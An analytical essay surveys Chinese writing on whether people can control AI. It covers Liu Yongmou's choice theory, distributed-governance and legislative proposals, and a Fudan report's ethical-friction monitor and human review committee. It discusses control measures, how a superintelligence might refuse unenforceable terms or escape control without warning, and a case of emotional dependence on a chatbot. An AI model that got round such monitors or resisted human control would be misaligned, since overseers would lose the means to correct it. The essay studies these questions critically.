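Sun and Wang compare the process to Hegel's master, who comes to depend on his slave. They offer little evidence that it has gone beyond its early stages, and writing tidy prompts does not in itself change a person's morals. Still, the mechanism is plausible and resembles Liu's account of smartphone addiction. It also poses a problem for the choice theory, because if AI changes what people value, it may change what they are willing to sacrifice. A society could then lose the will to control AI before it noticed any need to.

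Sun and Wang recommend a balance between two subjects, humanity and AI, though they admit that present AI is only a "quasi-subject" and that equality exists at the level of ideas. Their practical measures are less egalitarian. Designers would give each model a limited life, perhaps with a function that gradually reduces its performance until it stops working, and would restrict its abilities, computing power, data and social influence. Humanity and AI are not equals if one decides how long the other lives, so the measures would suit Liu's limited technocracy better than the theory Sun and Wang pair them with.

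### Who would do the controlling

Policy scholars and lawyers pay more attention than Liu does to the companies, regulators and users who would have to act. In *分布式 AI治理* ("Distributed AI Governance"), Jiang Xiaojuan (2025), a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, asks why governments agree so readily on principles and do so little with them. She notes that organisations issued at least 200 sets of AI principles and frameworks between 2016 and mid-2022. The European Union took more than three years to bring its AI Act from a draft into force, and ChatGPT appeared in the meantime. Regulators understand particular uses of AI less well than the people involved in them, and their incentives to govern AI are weaker than companies' incentives to develop it.

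Jiang therefore wants many voluntary communities whose members follow shared rules and use technical means to check that they can trust one another. Companies would join to protect their reputations, keep their users and sell abroad. In early 2025, for instance, Tencent introduced terms for its assistant Yuanbao that gave the company permanent and irrevocable rights over what users uploaded and what the AI generated. Users protested, and Tencent revised the terms three times by 5 March, without any statement from the government.

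That case shows how scattered individuals can act together to control a technology company, which fills part of the gap in Liu's theory. But the users could see the offending terms and easily move to a rival. They would have much less power over a dangerous experiment inside a laboratory, and a correction afterwards might come too late. Jiang keeps a role for state power here, with severe penalties for malicious use, compulsory transparency, and stricter controls in fields such as the military and finance.

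She also says that Rawls's veil of ignorance no longer helps governments win acceptance for public decisions, because everyone now knows what they stand to gain or lose. Her claim is compatible with Liu's new veil because the two concern different kinds of ignorance. A lorry driver may know exactly what he would lose to self-driving vehicles next year but have no idea how people and machines will live together in thirty years. If she and Liu are both right, agreement is harder than either of them suggests, because people understand their own losses better than the danger they share.

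Xue Lan, who chairs China's National Expert Committee on AI Governance, gives an example of this in *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026). He recalls that Californian regulators considered self-driving technology ready for long-distance haulage but did not expect quick adoption, because the drivers' unions opposed it. He uses the example to argue against technological determinism. In his view, technology and society shape each other, and AI needs a system of computing infrastructure, rules, organisations and public trust, much as cars needed roads, insurance and traffic law. He adds that AI agents may join human teams, but that people should keep the final decision.

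Xue's version of co-evolution is more useful to Liu than the general theory he criticises, because it deals with institutions that people can change. It also offers historical evidence on a dispute that Liu thinks evidence cannot settle, though the unions acted for their members and not for humanity. Xue's history of the car is less encouraging, because once Americans had built suburbs around the car and countries had come to depend on imported oil, giving it up would have been much harder than restricting it early. If AI follows the same course, the sacrifice that Liu asks about will grow each year it is put off.

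Sun Xiaoxia (2026), a law professor at Zhejiang University, warns in *中國人工智能立法* ("AI Legislation in China") against the opposite mistake of regulating everything early. The paper comes from a legal philosophy forum in October 2025, according to the editors of *Twenty-First Century*, the Hong Kong journal that published it. Sun divides the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into *zhi*, the ability to understand and judge, and *neng*, the ability to perform. Many present systems perform far better than they judge, and he thinks this mismatch explains much of the risk. How much it matters depends on the task. A system that cannot explain itself may be acceptable in a game but not in a court or hospital.

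China's AI law should therefore weigh performance against judgement according to the task, instead of starting from a list of risks. Judges and teachers would put human judgement before efficiency, while factories and media companies could put efficiency first within limits. Nobody can directly observe whether a machine understands, so regulators would test its behaviour, such as whether it explains its answers, corrects its errors and copes with unfamiliar data. He doesn't regard AI as fully responsible for what it does, and thinks responsibility should in most cases stay with developers, deployers and users.

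This is a legal counterpart to Liu's rule that technical methods belong in certain fields and on certain occasions. It also offers something to measure, whereas Liu sees only an argument over the name "artificial general intelligence". Sun Xiaoxia is less persuasive when he attributes much public fear to the conjunction fallacy, the error of thinking several events more likely together than one of them alone. A single loss of control could be enough, and the chance that at least one feared outcome occurs is at least as high as the chance of the likeliest one, even though all of them together are less likely than any one alone.

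### What to slow down or give up

These writers do not all put the three questions in the same terms, so the following classification is partly an interpretation.

| Position | Tool or something more | Whether people can control it | Slowing or forgoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | A tool by commitment, though close to an "other" | If they have the will and accept the sacrifice | Prefers steering to prohibition |
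| Wen Ping | Tool | Yes, through laws and institutions | No call to slow down |
| Wang and Zhang | Tool | Yes, with foresight and self-restraint | Halt some directions |
| Zeng | Superintelligence is more than a tool | Doubtful with present methods | Slow down for safety |
| Yang | Superintelligence is a new agent | Only if it accepts shutdown | Reviews ways to delay or weaken it |
| Xia | Superintelligence would have its own values | Not by alignment alone | Leaves the choice open |
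| Sun and Wang | A quasi-subject at present | Yes, with built-in limits | Limit each model's life, abilities and resources |
| Jiang | Does not make this the issue | Partly, through many communities and the state | Strict controls for high-risk uses |
| Sun Xiaoxia | Not a full bearer of responsibility | Yes, task by task | Opposes early, uniform restriction |
| Xue | A team member under human authority | Yes, through institutions | Concentrates on adoption |

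Whether a writer sees AI as a tool does not determine whether they support slowing its development. Wang and Zhang think AI is only a tool, yet they propose assessing lines of research in advance, which could halt some of them. They want specialists in technology and in ethics to make these assessments together, because they expect engineers, managers and officials to give too much weight to benefits, and humanities scholars and the public to raise moral objections that miss the technical problem. Sun and Wang go furthest towards treating AI as a subject, but they accept Bengio's view that nobody can now stop the worldwide development of its abilities.

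Of these writers, Zeng makes the clearest case for slowing down superintelligence. He says developers should not lower safety barriers out of fear that the barriers will reduce a model's abilities, and that the countries with the most advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. He also says that making superintelligence safe for everyone would take cooperation, even though one country might build the first one alone. He therefore wants an effective international institution, and regards the scientific panel and global dialogue that the United Nations set up in August 2025 as a start.

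Liu goes further than the *Qiushi* commentary by emphasizing sacrifice. Wen Ping proposes that China add measures such as laws, reviews and education, and promises that they will keep AI beneficial. These measures have drawbacks, but Wen does not ask readers to accept a weaker product, slower growth or a lost lead over a foreign rival. By Liu's standard, a government that wants control but will accept none of these losses has not really chosen control. Liu could press the point further, however, because the sacrifice he describes, the pleasure of a smartphone, is small compared with giving up a leading position in AI.

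Liu could agree with Zeng on slowing down without giving up the choice theory. People can choose to make that sacrifice, and it gives them time to find a training method, which they cannot produce by willpower. The two differ over competition, since Liu treats the global technological race as a given, while Zeng thinks governments have to prevent an AI arms race.

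## His public writing and the evidence of his influence

In the essay that presents the choice theory, Liu tells fellow philosophers of technology to produce research that society recognises and not to settle for publishing a few articles. His own writing for general readers goes back at least to 2016, when he defended Chinese technocracy in an American policy magazine. This public writing is less well documented than his academic work, and there is little evidence that it has influenced anyone.

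### Writing for general readers

Liu's popular books appear to include *技术的反叛* ("The Revolt of Technology") and *元宇宙陷阱* ("The Metaverse Trap"). The metaverse is the shared virtual world that technology companies were promoting around 2021 and 2022.

The choice-theory essay is the best example of how he writes about AI outside the journals. It seems to have begun as remarks at a meeting, because Liu refers to a talk Peng Lan, also of Renmin University, had given a few days earlier and takes up another participant's question. He also mentions a related paper about to appear in Tsinghua University's *Global Media Journal*. Its first audience was therefore academic, but the Chinese site Aisixiang made the text available to anyone.

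Its first heading refers to anxiety about "losing jobs". The jobs are those of philosophers of technology, whose subject economists and lawyers are taking over, though a reader might expect a discussion of automation. Liu bases his main claim, that control over technology depends on what people will sacrifice, on the familiar example of the smartphone. By contrast, his 2023 paper with Tan Taicheng goes through definitions, a survey and the data behind the health codes before making any recommendations.

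The title of Liu's January 2024 newspaper article calls value alignment a dangerous attempt. His academic article on artificial general intelligence, from the same year, is much more guarded. In it, he groups statements about the technology by who makes them and asks policymakers to weigh them all carefully.

The looser style makes him easier to follow, but it also lets him skip steps in his arguments. He calls the acceptance of human extinction laughable without giving the argument a journal referee would probably have asked for. He also brings up extinction and Skynet, though the academic article treats such visions of the future as one more kind of talk that policymakers should handle with care.

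### Citations and translation

Xia Yonghong cites Liu's 2024 newspaper article for the point that human values change, but the remedy Xia proposes, value symbiosis, is not Liu's. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue build on Xia's idea of symbiosis and not on the point he cites from Liu, so their work is weak evidence that Liu's influence extended beyond Xia.

Nawaf al-Ahmari translated Liu's choice-theory essay into Arabic and the Arabic platform Mana published it, so Liu has had at least one attentive reader abroad. Both presumably thought that Arabic readers would want a Chinese view of technology and control, but publication does not show how many people read the essay. The translation keeps the closing description of the theory as Marxist, which readers far from Chinese politics may understand quite differently from readers in Beijing.

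Quotation in the national press would show that editors consider Liu a suitable expert and his opinion publishable, but it would not show that officials had acted on that opinion.

### The Fudan report on superintelligence

Liu's clearest link to current work on AI governance is his role as one of nine expert advisers on *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Two research centres at Fudan University in Shanghai issued the report for the 2026 World AI Conference, in English in June and in Chinese in July. Yang Qingfeng led a writing team of twelve. Most were from Fudan, including several students, and one was a logician from Lanzhou University. The other advisers include Duan Weiwen, the philosopher whom Liu cites on putting ethics into technology.

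Yang and colleagues start from the problem that nobody has to obey ethics. Governments, companies and engineers have tried to make AI ethics more binding by turning principles into laws, institutional rules and code. Yang and colleagues think these methods suit present systems better than superintelligence, which they expect to change how people exist, not only what people can do.

Yang and colleagues call the resulting danger "spherical risk", after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. Sloterdijk describes people as living inside shared spaces that form them: "bubbles" such as a couple or a mother and child, large "globes" such as a nation, and the "foam" of modern societies, whose members are connected but separate. Yang and colleagues argue that people and AI now form such spaces together. On this view, a risk can grow inside a relationship by changing what a person believes and wants,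 so an assessor cannot treat it simply as an outside event with a probability and a severity.

Yang and colleagues' main case is the suicide of a 36-year-old American man in 2025, about two months after he formed an emotional attachment to Google's chatbot Gemini. His father sued Google. They interpret the death as the result of a distorted bubble, in which a machine took the place of a close person but could bear none of that person's responsibilities. The case is a serious reason to study emotional dependence, but it is poor evidence about superintelligence, because it concerns a chatbot that they describe as having no consciousness, and a company could try to prevent such cases with ordinary changes to its product.

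They propose "intelligent contract ethics", in which people and AI would live under terms that both sides can renegotiate. They compare the large technology companies to Hobbes's Leviathan, the all-powerful sovereign, and they compare people to Faust when they hand their judgement to machines in return for efficiency. They therefore want any such bargain to be revocable. They also distinguish their contract from the "smart contracts" used with blockchains, which execute automatically and leave no room for interpretation or mercy.

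The practical proposal is a system that would stop when it met a moral conflict it could not resolve:

1. The system monitors its exchanges with people continuously.
2. It looks for "ethical friction", using two public collections of human preferences about AI answers as a first guide.
3. If friction passes a set limit, it isolates the conflicting instructions and suspends the action.
4. A standing committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public decides the case.
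5. Engineers put the decision back into the system as a new rule.

The measure of friction is the most exact part of the plan. A language model gives each next piece of text, or token, a probability *p*, and its loss on that token is −log *p*, which is high when the token surprises it. The program subtracts the loss of a reference model from the loss of the working model and adds up the differences:

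*F* = Σ (loss of working model − loss of reference model)

If *F* is greater than a limit τ, which the sample code sets at 0.5, the program calls for an audit. Yang and colleagues borrow the idea from research by Marc Finzi and others on how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

Surprise is not the same as moral conflict. A page of unfamiliar chemistry could score high with nothing morally difficult in it, while a cruel request in ordinary words might score low. The sum also grows with length. If the working model does worse than the reference by an average of 0.01 per token, the sum reaches the limit after 50 tokens, which is a short paragraph. Dividing by the number of tokens would remove the effect of length, but the score would still confuse surprise with moral conflict.

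The logic is better suited to its job. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a system holding two incompatible rules could derive permission for anything. Yang and colleagues use a logic whose four values are true, false, both and neither. Suppose one rule requires a robot to enter a house to save someone, and a privacy rule forbids it. The system marks the statement as "both", which stops the contradiction from spreading. It then tries to show that the two rules are equivalent in light of some higher purpose. If it fails, a small language model describes the problem in plain words for the committee.

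But the person in the house may die while the committee is meeting, so suspending the action amounts to obeying the privacy rule. Someone therefore has to choose beforehand what an emergency system does by default when a case cannot wait.

Yang and colleagues propose that another system, an "ethicist AI", monitor the contract. It would map moral judgements without first deciding which are right. They expect people's ratings of theft to form a single cluster across cultures and ratings of abortion to form two, in which case the system should leave room for both views. For conflicts between legitimate claims, it would look for a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which no party can do better by changing only its own choice. In their example, a hospital gives young patients priority in 80 per cent of cases and old patients in 20 per cent, and the young owe the old some later service. They don't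 give the payoffs needed to derive those figures, and a stable equilibrium can still be unfair.

The ethicist AI would also test the contract against extreme scenarios and call the parties together to revise it if it found a fault. Yang and colleagues imagine that the human parties would by then include people with AI-enhanced minds, keepers of the system's cryptographic keys, and people who had refused enhancement. Each would have a vote equal to a superintelligence's. Yang and colleagues argue that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, which a superintelligence would have no reason to obey because people could not enforce it. The same reasoning counts against their plan, since people could not enforce a vote that the superintelligence had lost either. Equal votes are also hard to reconcile with the human committee, which has the final say elsewhere in the report.

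Their most usable advice is that regulators should ask how far a risk has advanced as well as how severe it is. They illustrate this with a story from the ancient philosopher Han Fei, in which the physician Bian Que warns a duke of an illness while it is still near the skin. The duke ignores him until it reaches the marrow and no treatment can help. Regulators could start with ethical guidance and move to compulsory measures, institutional controls and finally law as the problem deepens. This would suit the piecemeal reform that Liu favours, provided the early stages are visible, but it would be dangerous if a system escaped control without warning.

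The authors set an ambitious timetable of six months for the groundwork, then a year for regional trials and eighteen months for worldwide expansion. They want the system to catch at least 90 per cent of moral conflicts, but don't explain how anyone would count the ones it missed.

### What his name on the report shows

The list of advisers shows Liu's standing. He holds a Wu Yuzhang chair at Renmin University and has research posts there at the National Academy of Development and Strategy and an institute for AI governance. Such posts can bring a philosopher into contact with people who advise government, but they aren't evidence of what Liu told anyone or whether anyone took his advice.

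His place on the list also doesn't show that he shaped the report's conclusions or agrees with them. He probably disagrees on two points. Yang and colleagues call the view of AI as a tool short-termist, while Liu ends his essay by describing technology as a tool for building socialism. Yang and colleagues also sort ethical issues by their effect on innovation, and they count value alignment, like privacy, among the problems that engineers can largely solve in code. That is hard to reconcile with the newspaper article in which Liu calls alignment dangerous.

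An earlier report, *ASI: Minority Report*, released at the Shanghai Forum in April 2025, gives him a stronger claim to a part in this work. Yang and colleagues cite it and name its first three authors in Chinese as Yang Qingfeng, Liu Youmou (刘友谋) and Yan Hongxiu. "Liu Youmou" is almost certainly a misprint for Liu Yongmou, since the English version of the entry has "Liu, Y. M." and he and Yan are both advisers to the 2026 report. The ethicist AI first appeared in the 2025 report, only as a bare idea, so Liu may have had some part in its origin, though we can't tell from the joint authorship who thought of it.

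### Likeness to official language

Liu's insistence that people keep control of technology sounds much like the language of party journals. The *Qiushi* commentary of July 2026 treats AI as people's tool. A month earlier, Yang Jianlei (2026) made a similar case in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The Stronger AI Becomes, What Do We Need More?"), published in the party theory magazine *Red Flag Manuscripts*. He describes AI as a new "production tool" that extends human intellect but has no independent consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility, and says it should free people from dull and dangerous work. He also writes that machines are changing from passive tools into agents that actively cooperate with people, so his claim that AI is a tool concerns whom it serves more than how independently it works.

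Marx is a common source that explains this likeness without any influence from Liu. Chinese philosophers and party writers alike routinely use his account of machines as products and extensions of human labour, and it had been applied to AI before Liu proposed the choice theory. In *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* (2021), Yuan Wei argued from historical materialism that both the benefits and the risks of AI come from its use, which depends ultimately on how a society organises production. Influence could also run the other way, with Liu choosing words that officials already favour.

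The more distinctive parts of his theory would be a better test of his influence. If a policy text included the new veil of ignorance, or the question of what the country would give up to keep control of AI, it would be plausible that Liu had influenced it. A citation, a record of who advised the drafters, or an official's account of how the wording came about could then confirm this.
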